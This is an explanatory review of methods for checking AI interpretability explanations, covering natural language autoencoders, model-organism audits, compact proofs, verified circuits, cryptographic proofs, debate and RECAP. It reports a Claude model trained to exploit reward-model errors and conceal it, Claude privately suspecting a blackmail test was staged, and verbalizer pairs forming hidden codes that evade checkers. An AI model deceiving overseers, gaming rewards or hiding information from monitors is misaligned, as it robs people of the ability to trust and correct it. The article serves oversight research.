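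Dingeto exposed the codes by replacing the reconstructor with an independent one that had never seen the pair's explanations. Changing a coded claim affected the reconstruction 53 to 89% of the time with the original reconstructor, but only 8 to 23% of the time with the independent one. True claims kept their effect, so the independent reconstructor wasn't simply worse at reconstruction. Swapping the reconstructor is a useful check for someone who doesn't trust the supplier, although it requires training another one.

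Nobody has found private codes in the released NLAs. When Denamganaï had another model reword the Qwen NLA's explanations, the typical rewording moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as switching to the explanation of a different conversation would. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased their explanations, shuffled the bullet points and translated the text into French, and the scores dropped only slightly.

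These tests are good at finding codes that depend on exact wording. They could miss the sailor code, since a French translation would still mention a red lamp. Denamganaï also found that about 5% of rewordings seriously damaged the reconstruction even though they appeared to preserve the meaning, and reading the text didn't reveal which ones would. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough further training would probably produce unreadable codes.

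A dishonest supplier can also edit explanations specifically to raise their score. When Dingeto had an adversary insert lies into explanations and then do this, the edits removed about 87% of the score penalty for lying. The score therefore doesn't reliably reject false explanations, as a verification advantage requires. Dingeto's remedy is to train the target model itself so that chosen facts stay easy to read.

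### Findings that held up

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already published many of these warnings. They wrote that nothing in the training objective ties an explanation to the meaning of the activation, and they advise people to read explanations for themes, trust claims more when they recur at several nearby words, and confirm anything important by another method. (Šekrst and Geld object less to the paper than to Anthropic's announcement, which described the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text.)

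The best case for NLAs is that this advice has led to discoveries. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended with a reply in Russian, the NLA explanations referred to Russian even before the user mentioned vodka, the first obvious clue. Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the vodka to champagne. In five such conversations, each with a different language, the explanations repeatedly mentioned the language Claude was about to use and rarely mentioned others.

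This suggested to the researchers that Claude had learned to guess a user's "real" native language. They suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. The NLA gave them a good lead, but anyone with access to the data could confirm the finding without trusting the NLA.

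In another case, the researchers gave Claude a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA explanations suggested that Claude had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that instead of the calculator. Tracing the features involved with a separate method supported this account.

The researchers also tested some explanations by editing them. When Claude had to rhyme with "grab it", the explanation of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and its carrots to cheese, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to Claude's activation. About half of the time, Claude then ended the next line with "mouse" or "house", though some of the lines were odd. Replacing the activation with the reconstruction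 of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6.

In a similar experiment, Claude's instructions said that even numbers earned a reward, but the user asked for an odd one. Claude nearly always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and adding the resulting difference to Claude's activations made odd numbers much more common. This is better evidence than the rhyme experiment, because the edit contained no odd number for Claude to repeat. But as Šekrst and Geld point out, Claude might respond to the added difference as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers carry a penalty. The edit shows that the reconstructor can turn such a statement into a change that affects Claude's output, but it is weaker evidence that Claude held the belief described in the original explanation.

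The hardest findings to confirm concern whether Claude believes it is being tested. In a safety test where Claude had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, one explanation contained the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", but Claude never mentioned this suspicion in its written reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the explanations at 50 random points in each transcript for similar statements. In 10 of 16 sets of tests, they found them in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those 10 sets Claude never voiced the suspicion. The rate in Anthropic's internal coding sessions was 4%.

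Nobody can directly check what Claude believed, so the researchers checked whether the rate changed as expected. It was higher in tests than in real use. It generally fell when they made the prompts more realistic, and it rose or fell when they pushed Claude's activations towards or away from a pattern associated with being tested. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. But that state could represent artificial-sounding prompts or the format of a benchmark, and the rate would still have changed the same way. Researchers face the same difficulty when they label a feature "deception".

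### Auditing a model with a planted secret

Researchers can get a known answer by training it into a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit the errors of a reward model, a program that scores responses during training. Claude's training data included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 such errors, including giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Anthropic then trained Claude to exploit 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so.

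An AI agent then had to work out why the model behaved strangely. Agents with an NLA could find the cause without seeing any training data, which agents with earlier tools could not do reliably. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA explanations, and found some that described the response as an instance of known reward-model biases. Agents with a sparse autoencoder found features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

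The NLA didn't help in every condition. Agents that could search just the first stage of the training data soon found the documents about the study, and an NLA didn't help them further. The choice of layer also mattered, since explanations from an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned some of the biases but not the reward model. The grading may also have favoured the NLA slightly, because the researchers had extended the rules so that an agent could win by citing statements about the bias found inside the model, which is the kind of evidence an NLA produces.

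A larger doubt is whether success on a planted secret predicts success on a real one. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) examined models with harmless planted habits, which researchers call model organisms. The models believed false facts about baking cakes, favoured Italian food, or brought up submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. For each habit, the researchers used seven training methods, adjusted so that the models showed the habit about equally often. They made 61 models this way and another 96 by training fresh models on other models' outputs.

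Interpretability tools succeeded far more often on some of these models than on others with the same habit. The training method that made models easiest to interpret often differed from one habit or tool to another. Models that learned the habit during a more realistic version of ordinary training were often harder to interpret, and models trained on another model's outputs were generally much harder.

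Szablewski and colleagues tested activation oracles and three other tools, but not NLAs, on models with only about a billion parameters. Their finding therefore doesn't refute Anthropic's result, but it makes it hard to generalise from one model with a planted behaviour. The NLA may also have been helped by the fact that Anthropic's model was trained on documents that described and named its hidden behaviour, which gave the verbalizer a ready-made phrase to produce. A model that developed a bad habit by accident would probably not have been trained on such documents.

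### Does an NLA add anything to the input text?

A verbalizer could do well on many tests by guessing what the model had just read and adding plausible commentary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably score highly on all their basic evaluations. If an NLA only guessed the input and added commentary, a checker would do better to read the input directly.

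The extra material may also come from information stored in the verbalizer instead of from the activation, a point for which Lek and colleagues cite 2026 work by Millicent Li and colleagues. In the audit, the verbalizer had started as a copy of the planted model, so it already contained some information about the Oxford study and may have drawn on that when it mentioned the study. The mention helped the auditor either way, but a claim drawn from the verbalizer's stored information can't show what the planted model was using at that moment.

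Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a test that separates these possibilities. They used three copies of each of four open models. Each copy had learned to hint at a different secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it. The researchers gave all three copies the same prompts, which contained none of the words, and used the original model's NLA, which had never been trained on any of the copies.

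The explanations named a copy's own secret word at 12 to 25% of prompt positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. Since the prompt and the verbalizer were the same each time, the difference must have come from the activations. An NLA can therefore reveal something that isn't in the text.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave the verbalizer activations that no text had produced. They took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man" and added the one for "woman", and did the same for about 30,000 analogies built from 573 pairs of words, such as countries and their capitals. At the position of the word, the explanations included the expected answer (here, "queen") 80 to 87% of the time and almost never included the subtracted word. A verbalizer that only guessed at a nearby text would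 be unlikely to produce these results.

They also subtracted the original model's activations from those of copies that each had a secret word, and had the NLA describe the difference. This recovered the word for most copies. An auditor who has the original model can make the same comparison without knowing the secret. Any word that keeps appearing in the descriptions is a lead the auditor can follow up by questioning the model.

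Both studies used small, narrow changes to a model, which Szablewski and colleagues warn may be unrealistically easy to detect. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tried to detect a broader change, in which training on bad medical advice or risky financial tips makes a model misbehave more generally. On this task, the NLAs did better than a method that used only the model's outputs but worse than the best existing methods for comparing two models.

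Compute limits how much of a model anyone can examine this way. Anthropic's NLAs write about 500 tokens for every activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every position in a transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens. Torrielli and colleagues found that a simple program could choose positions from the layout of the conversation alone. On three of their four datasets, explaining only the best 5% of positions achieved nearly 96% of the success rate of explaining them all. This reduces the compute needed to look for a known kind of threat, but it helps less with ruling out every threat, because the program learned where to look from examples of the threats it was meant to find.

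## Explanation formats built to be checked

An NLA's reconstruction score covers several sentences at once, so one false claim among them hardly changes it. An explanation is easier to check when it is split into separate claims that each predict something observable. Researchers have also tried approaches that could give stronger guarantees, including mathematical proofs, structured debates, and models trained so that other tools can read them.

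### One claim at a time

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, describe a system called FAX that tests its own explanations before showing them to anyone. It explains networks that play Crafter, a game about gathering materials and making tools. The researchers trained three such networks, one to seek diamonds, one to hoard items and one to avoid attacking monsters. FAX works in four steps:

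1. A language model drafts an explanation of a network's move, using the output of standard explanation tools.
2. It splits the draft into claims, such as "the network made a stone pickaxe because it wanted iron".
3. For each doubtful claim, it plans up to three tests. Here it could remove the iron from the scene and run the network again.
4. If the network still makes the pickaxe, FAX drops or rewrites the claim. If the move changes as predicted, FAX keeps the claim. It leaves out or hedges any claim that the tests couldn't settle.

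To score each explanation, an evaluator model used it to make five predictions about what the network would do in altered scenes, and the researchers ran the network to see which came true. FAX's explanations averaged 46% over 41 scenarios, compared with 20% for the best rival system. The same pipeline scored 17% without the tests, and 18% when the language model was asked to reflect on its draft instead of testing it. The untested explanations were as fluent and informative as the tested ones, so a reader judging by plausibility would not have noticed the difference.

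Testing raised the language model's token use from about 14,900 to 38,700 per question. Someone who receives the finished claims can check them with much less computation, because rerunning the game-playing network on an edited scene doesn't require a language model.

One model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the explanations, chose the tests and derived the predictions for scoring. The network's move decided each test, so Qwen3-32B couldn't pass a claim just by approving of it. But whoever chooses a test can choose an easy one. Taking away the stone would stop the network from making a stone pickaxe for any purpose, so the claim about iron would pass that test even if it were false. The method is sound only if the checker picks the tests and picks them well. The score also doesn't account for omissions, and Kim and colleagues point out that an explanation making a few simple claims may get easier predictions.

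They found another weakness when they applied FAX to classifiers trained on three well-known datasets, about diabetes, credit and reoffending. A language model that never consulted the classifiers wrote explanations that scored 74%, compared with 70% for FAX and 50% for chance. The language model could predict much of a diabetes classifier's behavior from general knowledge, such as that high glucose suggests diabetes. When the researchers removed each classifier's most important input and retrained it, the language model's score fell but FAX's didn't. A checker should therefore prefer predictions that someone who knows the subject but not the classifier would get wrong.

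*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents ELIA, a web application that analyses the 7-billion-parameter language model OLMo-2 with several interpretability tools. A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, describes the results for non-specialists, then splits its description into claims to be checked. A program compares numerical claims, such as which layer was most active, with the data from the analysis. Qwen itself judges looser claims, such as "early layers handle syntax".

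Across all the tools, 628 of 667 claims (94%) passed. The scores for circuit explanations are described as "uniformly perfect" in the paper's text but are 96 to 98% in its table. Eidt and Feldhus try to stop Qwen from approving its own mistakes by using fixed settings and strict rules. Fixed settings make Qwen's verdicts repeatable, but not necessarily correct.

Even the numerical check only shows that the description matches the analysis, which Qwen helped to write and which may not match OLMo-2. Qwen labels each feature in a traced circuit from the tokens that activate it most, which is how overbroad labels arise. If it gives the label "JSON syntax" to a feature that responds to curly brackets of any kind, a description that repeats the label still passes the check. Eidt and Feldhus tested the circuits separately and found that ablating the traced features and paths changed OLMo-2's output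 much more than ablating random ones. This is evidence that those parts matter, but it doesn't test what Qwen wrote about them.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

A proof can cover inputs that nobody tried, unlike tests on edited inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used an explanation of a small network to prove how often the network is right. The network takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and is trained to output the largest. It has one layer with a single attention head, no neurons, and about 8,300 parameters. The researchers trained 151 of these networks, with an average accuracy of 99.92%.

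There are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so anyone can find the exact accuracy by trying them all. This takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations and requires no understanding of the network. Trying every input would be impossible for a large model, so the researchers looked for shorter proofs.

They first worked out how the networks do the task. The head puts more weight on larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so 50 gets about 12 times as much weight as 48. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

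Each proof has two parts, a program and a theorem about the program. The program takes the network's parameters and calculates a percentage. The theorem guarantees that, for any parameters, this percentage is no higher than the network's true accuracy. A checker has to verify the theorem just once and can then run the program on any network of this kind. The explanation only guides the design of the program. If it is false, the program will return a low percentage, but never one above the true accuracy, so the method is sound whoever supplied the explanation.

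One of the programs replaces each input with simpler ones. For the input 12, 31, 50, 7, the simpler inputs keep the largest number (50) and the last number (7) and use at most one other, as in 12, 12, 50, 7 and 31, 31, 50, 7. The researchers proved that if a network with this design outputs 50 on all the simpler inputs, it also outputs 50 on the original. Many inputs share the same simpler ones, so the program has far fewer cases to check. If any simpler input fails, the program counts the original as wrong, even though the network may get it right.

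Shorter programs rely on more of the explanation. They group all sufficiently small numbers and assume the worst case for them, or they replace some of the network's parameter matrices with simple approximations.

| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Simplify each input to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat small numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |
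| Also approximate two tables of parameters | 2 million | 61.0% |
| The same, with cruder limits on the error | 4 million | 0.0003% |

The proved accuracy falls as the proofs get shorter, because each simplification leaves out something the network does. When Gross and colleagues compared proofs of the same length across the 151 networks, the proved accuracy tended to be higher where the simplification fitted the network better. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a mechanism, however researchers arrived at it. A good explanation should allow a short proof of an accuracy close to the true one. The proof has to be short because trying every input gives the exact accuracy without explaining how the network works.

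The grade also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. The proofs in the last two rows of the table use the same account of the network, but one proves 61% and the other almost nothing. A true explanation can therefore get a low grade, and a checker can't always tell whether the explanation is wrong or the proof technique is weak.

The proofs also concern average accuracy. A guarantee of 95.3% allows mistakes on up to about 790,000 inputs, although these networks actually make about 13,000. A planted trigger that made the network misbehave could be among the inputs that the proof doesn't cover. A proof also needs a precise statement, such as "names the largest number", and "never deceives anyone" isn't precise enough.

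The main obstacle to using the method on larger models is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. After an explanation accounts for the main pattern in a network, small irregularities remain, and a proof must allow for the worst way these could combine. Suppose 100 parts of a network each add an error of +1 or −1. If the signs are random, the total will be within 20 of zero about 95% of the time, but a proof that can't rule out all the signs matching has to allow for an error of 100. In the real networks, when the researchers approximated several tables separately, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the proof useless.

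Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. They suggest that future work might settle for arguments about the typical case. These would give less assurance to someone checking an untrusted supplier, because a supplier who helped build the network could make it atypical.

### Circuits that provably match the network

A proof can also show that a circuit agrees with the full network on every input in some region, for example on every image that differs only slightly from a given one. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) does this by joining the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A program called a verifier then calculates whether the two outputs could differ by more than a chosen amount anywhere in the region.

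The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and goes through its components in turn, removing each one if the verifier confirms that the outputs will still agree. A second version of the search, run for comparison, tested each removal only on sample inputs. The experiments used small image-recognition networks.

| Images | Sampled circuits that held across the region | Time to find a sampled circuit | Time to find a proved circuit |
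|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 0.2 seconds | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 0.3 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 0.1 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes |

Most of the sampled circuits matched the network on the inputs used to find them but not on all nearby inputs. The proved circuits all matched it on the nearby inputs too, and they were only slightly larger than the sampled ones.

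Hadad and colleagues also address the choice of baseline, which can hide what a component does. They prove that the circuit still works when the removed components take any values that inputs in the region could give them, rather than replacing those values with zeros or averages. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages passed this stricter test.

The times in the table are for finding a circuit. Checking that an existing circuit agrees with the model takes only one run of the verifier, whereas the search needs a run for every component. The check is sound, and the supplier can't influence it. It sometimes rejects a good circuit, because verifiers usually save time by calculating conservative bounds on the output. The larger problems are that the guarantee covers only small regions around chosen inputs and that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models.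 Hadad and colleagues expect verifiers to improve.

Proving that a circuit agrees with the network also doesn't show that it is the only circuit that does. One of their examples is a toy network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and combines the outputs of six parts with XOR. The result always equals the second input. One part outputs the second input, so it is a perfect circuit by itself. Two other parts form another perfect circuit, since one outputs the first input, the other outputs the XOR of both inputs, and combining the two with XOR gives the second input. The two circuits share no parts, and each fails if any of its parts is removed. A supplier could prove either one correct on every possible input.

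A checker might ask for the smallest circuit, but finding it can take far too long. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard it is to find various kinds of circuit in multi-layer perceptrons, which are networks of neurons without attention. Many of these searches are NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast on every network. Some stay hard even when the network has few layers or an approximate answer is enough. These are worst-case results, so the networks people train may be easier.

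Some explanations are hard to find but easy to check, like the factors of a large number. One problem that Adolfi and colleagues studied is finding a circuit with at most a certain number of neurons that gives the network's answer on one particular input. Anyone can check a proposed circuit by counting its neurons and running it once. Such a circuit explains very little, because it only has to be right about one input. A circuit that agreed with the network on every input would explain much more, but running it a few times can't establish that agreement. Some of the problems they studied are so hard that, under assumptions most computer scientists accept, there is no fast general method even for checking a proposed answer.

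Adolfi and colleagues recommend settling for a quasi-minimal circuit, which contains at least one component it can't work without but may include many it doesn't need. Finding one takes about 10 tests in a network with 1,000 components, because each test can halve the range still to be searched. The checker learns of a component that the circuit depends on, but not which of the others are unnecessary.

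### Proving that the supplier followed the method

Cryptography can establish that a supplier applied an agreed method to an agreed model. *ExpProof*, by Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, gives the example of a bank that keeps its model secret but has to explain why it turned down a loan. The bank first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the model's parameters without revealing them. With each decision, it sends the customer an explanation and a proof that it computed the explanation from those parameters using a standard method called LIME. For small networks, creating the proof took at most a minute and a half, and checking it took 0.12 seconds.

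The bank can't secretly use a more innocent-looking model for its explanations, or tune the method's settings to get the explanation it wants. But LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one customer's data, and the proof is valid even if the formula fits badly. Yadav and colleagues measure the quality of the fit separately. The check is sound and takes little computation, but it establishes only that the explanation is genuine LIME output, not that it is faithful to the model.

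### Debating an explanation

Debate is a proposed way to judge arguments that are too long for anyone to check in full and too informal to prove. Two AIs argue about a claim in front of a human judge. In one version, the first debater splits the claim into smaller claims, the second picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until they reach a claim the judge can settle directly. The judge therefore has to check only one path through the argument. This is meant to make lying a losing strategy, because an honest opponent would lead the judge to the false step.

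In 2020, Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported a serious problem with debate. When they had people debate physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that nobody could locate. They called these obfuscated arguments.

Suppose, for example, that a debater falsely claims that 8,051 is prime. Any number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, which is just under 90 here. The debater splits the claim into "no prime up to 40 divides it" and "no prime from 41 to 89 divides it". An honest opponent finds the factor 83 and disputes the second half.

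Now suppose the number is the product of two 1,000-digit primes, and the debater splits the claim in the same way. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, so the opponent knows that one half of the argument must be wrong. But to know which half, the opponent would need to know roughly how large the smaller factor is, and anyone who could answer that question repeatedly could factor the number. The opponent can therefore say only that there is a mistake somewhere, which a dishonest opponent could also say about a sound argument. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, describes this as a problem of unequal effort, because the dishonest strategy takes little computation and the honest reply may take far too much.

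In the factoring example, the honest debater could explain the fast test to the judge. Barnes and Christiano found the physics cases harder because the honest arguments, like the dishonest ones, were long and could fail at any of many steps. As far as they could tell, they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying, but they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for a single flaw or robust enough to hold despite a few.

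An explanation of a network could go wrong in the same way. A supplier might claim that nothing in a network reacts to a certain company's name, and support this with a separate argument about each of 1,000 components. An opponent with long experience of such networks may be confident that the claim is false but unable to say which component is responsible. To find out, the opponent would have to work out the mechanism, which is the work the explanation was supposed to save.

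*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes new rules under which one AI, the prover, still splits the claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true, instead of having to find the false one. The prover then has to dispute one of those probabilities, and the debate moves on to that claim. If the prover has hidden an error so well that it can't find it either, it will struggle to show that any of the probabilities is wrong.

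The paper proves that an honest estimator with about as much computation as a dishonest prover wins this game on average, even if the prover obfuscates. It also proves that an honest prover can win if it can split its claim into solvable parts in a stable way, which roughly means that small errors in the estimator's probabilities don't change the conclusion.

An argument with 100 independent steps that must all be true is unstable. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being true, the whole argument has a 90% chance. At 99% per step, it has only a 37% chance, yet an estimator could easily confuse 99.9% with 99%. By contrast, if a programmer runs ten independent tests that each have a 50% chance of exposing a fault, a faulty program would pass them all about 0.1% of the time. If the chance per test is really 45%, it would still pass them all only 0.25% of the time. In a similar example from the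 paper, the prover has to supply enough tests that the code is probably right, even though no single test is convincing.

When the prover can't find a stable argument, the estimator wins and the judge rejects the claim. This rule protects soundness, but it also rejects some true explanations. That may matter a great deal for interpretability, because the claim that none of a network's 1,000 components is harmful has the same form as the unstable argument, in that one false part makes the whole claim false. A supplier needs only one stable argument for the same conclusion and might find one, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that one exists.

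In online discussion of the paper, one researcher praised the mathematics but didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Another replied that it should change the minds of anyone who had thought obfuscation could make dishonest arguments win, because under the new rules it can only make honest arguments fail. The same person thought the practical value of debate depends on how much it costs to train AIs to do it.

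### Training a model to be readable

The methods so far leave the network unchanged. Dingeto, who found that NLAs can develop private codes, tried changing the network so that a checker can read chosen facts from its activations. The method, called RECAP, adds a task to the model's training. Simple classifiers attached to one layer use its activations to predict facts about the text that the developer has chosen, such as whether particular words have appeared recently. Training adjusts the model along with the classifiers, so the model learns to keep those facts in a form that a simple classifier can read.

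A classifier trained together with a model might rely on an arrangement that no other classifier could use. To guard against this, Dingeto fitted new probes to each finished model and measured success only with those. In one run with 512 chosen words, the original classifiers appeared to do well, but the new probes couldn't detect the words. Most of the words are rare, so the original classifiers had scored well by nearly always predicting that a word was absent. Giving the rare cases more weight in training solved the problem.

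Dingeto then used the probes to check an NLA's descriptions of activations from Pythia-160M, by having a probe rate the NLA's claims about which words had appeared. Dingeto measured success by AUC, the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen true claim higher than a randomly chosen false one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgment. The AUC was 0.965 with RECAP and 0.823 for a control model trained without it.

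A harder test used Dingeto's adversary, which picks the lies that the reconstruction score penalises least. The probe still flagged the lies in the RECAP model with an AUC of 0.95, while the AUC for the control fell to 0.51, no better than guessing. Even when the adversary knew how the probe worked, the AUC for RECAP was 0.91. Editing an explanation doesn't alter the activation, so a probe that can reliably read the chosen words from the activation provides evidence that the adversary can't change.

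For claims about the chosen words, this comes close to a verification advantage. True claims mostly pass, and false ones mostly fail even when an adversary has picked them. Fitting a probe takes little effort because anyone can see which words are in a text. The evidence is statistical, though, and comes from one small model.

Most of the burden of RECAP falls on the developer. With 64 chosen words, the model gave the right next token about 1% less probability on average, a loss too small to distinguish from zero. With 512 words, the loss was 13 to 18%. The words also become harder to read within a few hundred steps of further training unless the developer keeps training on the extra task. A checker who receives a finished model can't add RECAP without training the model again.

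RECAP doesn't help with content that nobody designated. On words outside the chosen set, the AUC was 0.66 with RECAP and 0.70 without it. Someone using RECAP to check for a hidden motive would have to name the motive in advance and supply correctly labeled training examples. Those labels are easy to produce for whether a word has appeared, but not for whether a model is trying to deceive someone.

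The probe also shows only what information an activation stores, not whether the model uses it. When Dingeto patched the activations that held the chosen words, the model's behaviour barely changed, so the model may not have been using that information. Activations can also be shaped to mislead the tools that read them. Dingeto did not test this, because the adversary could change only the text of the explanation.
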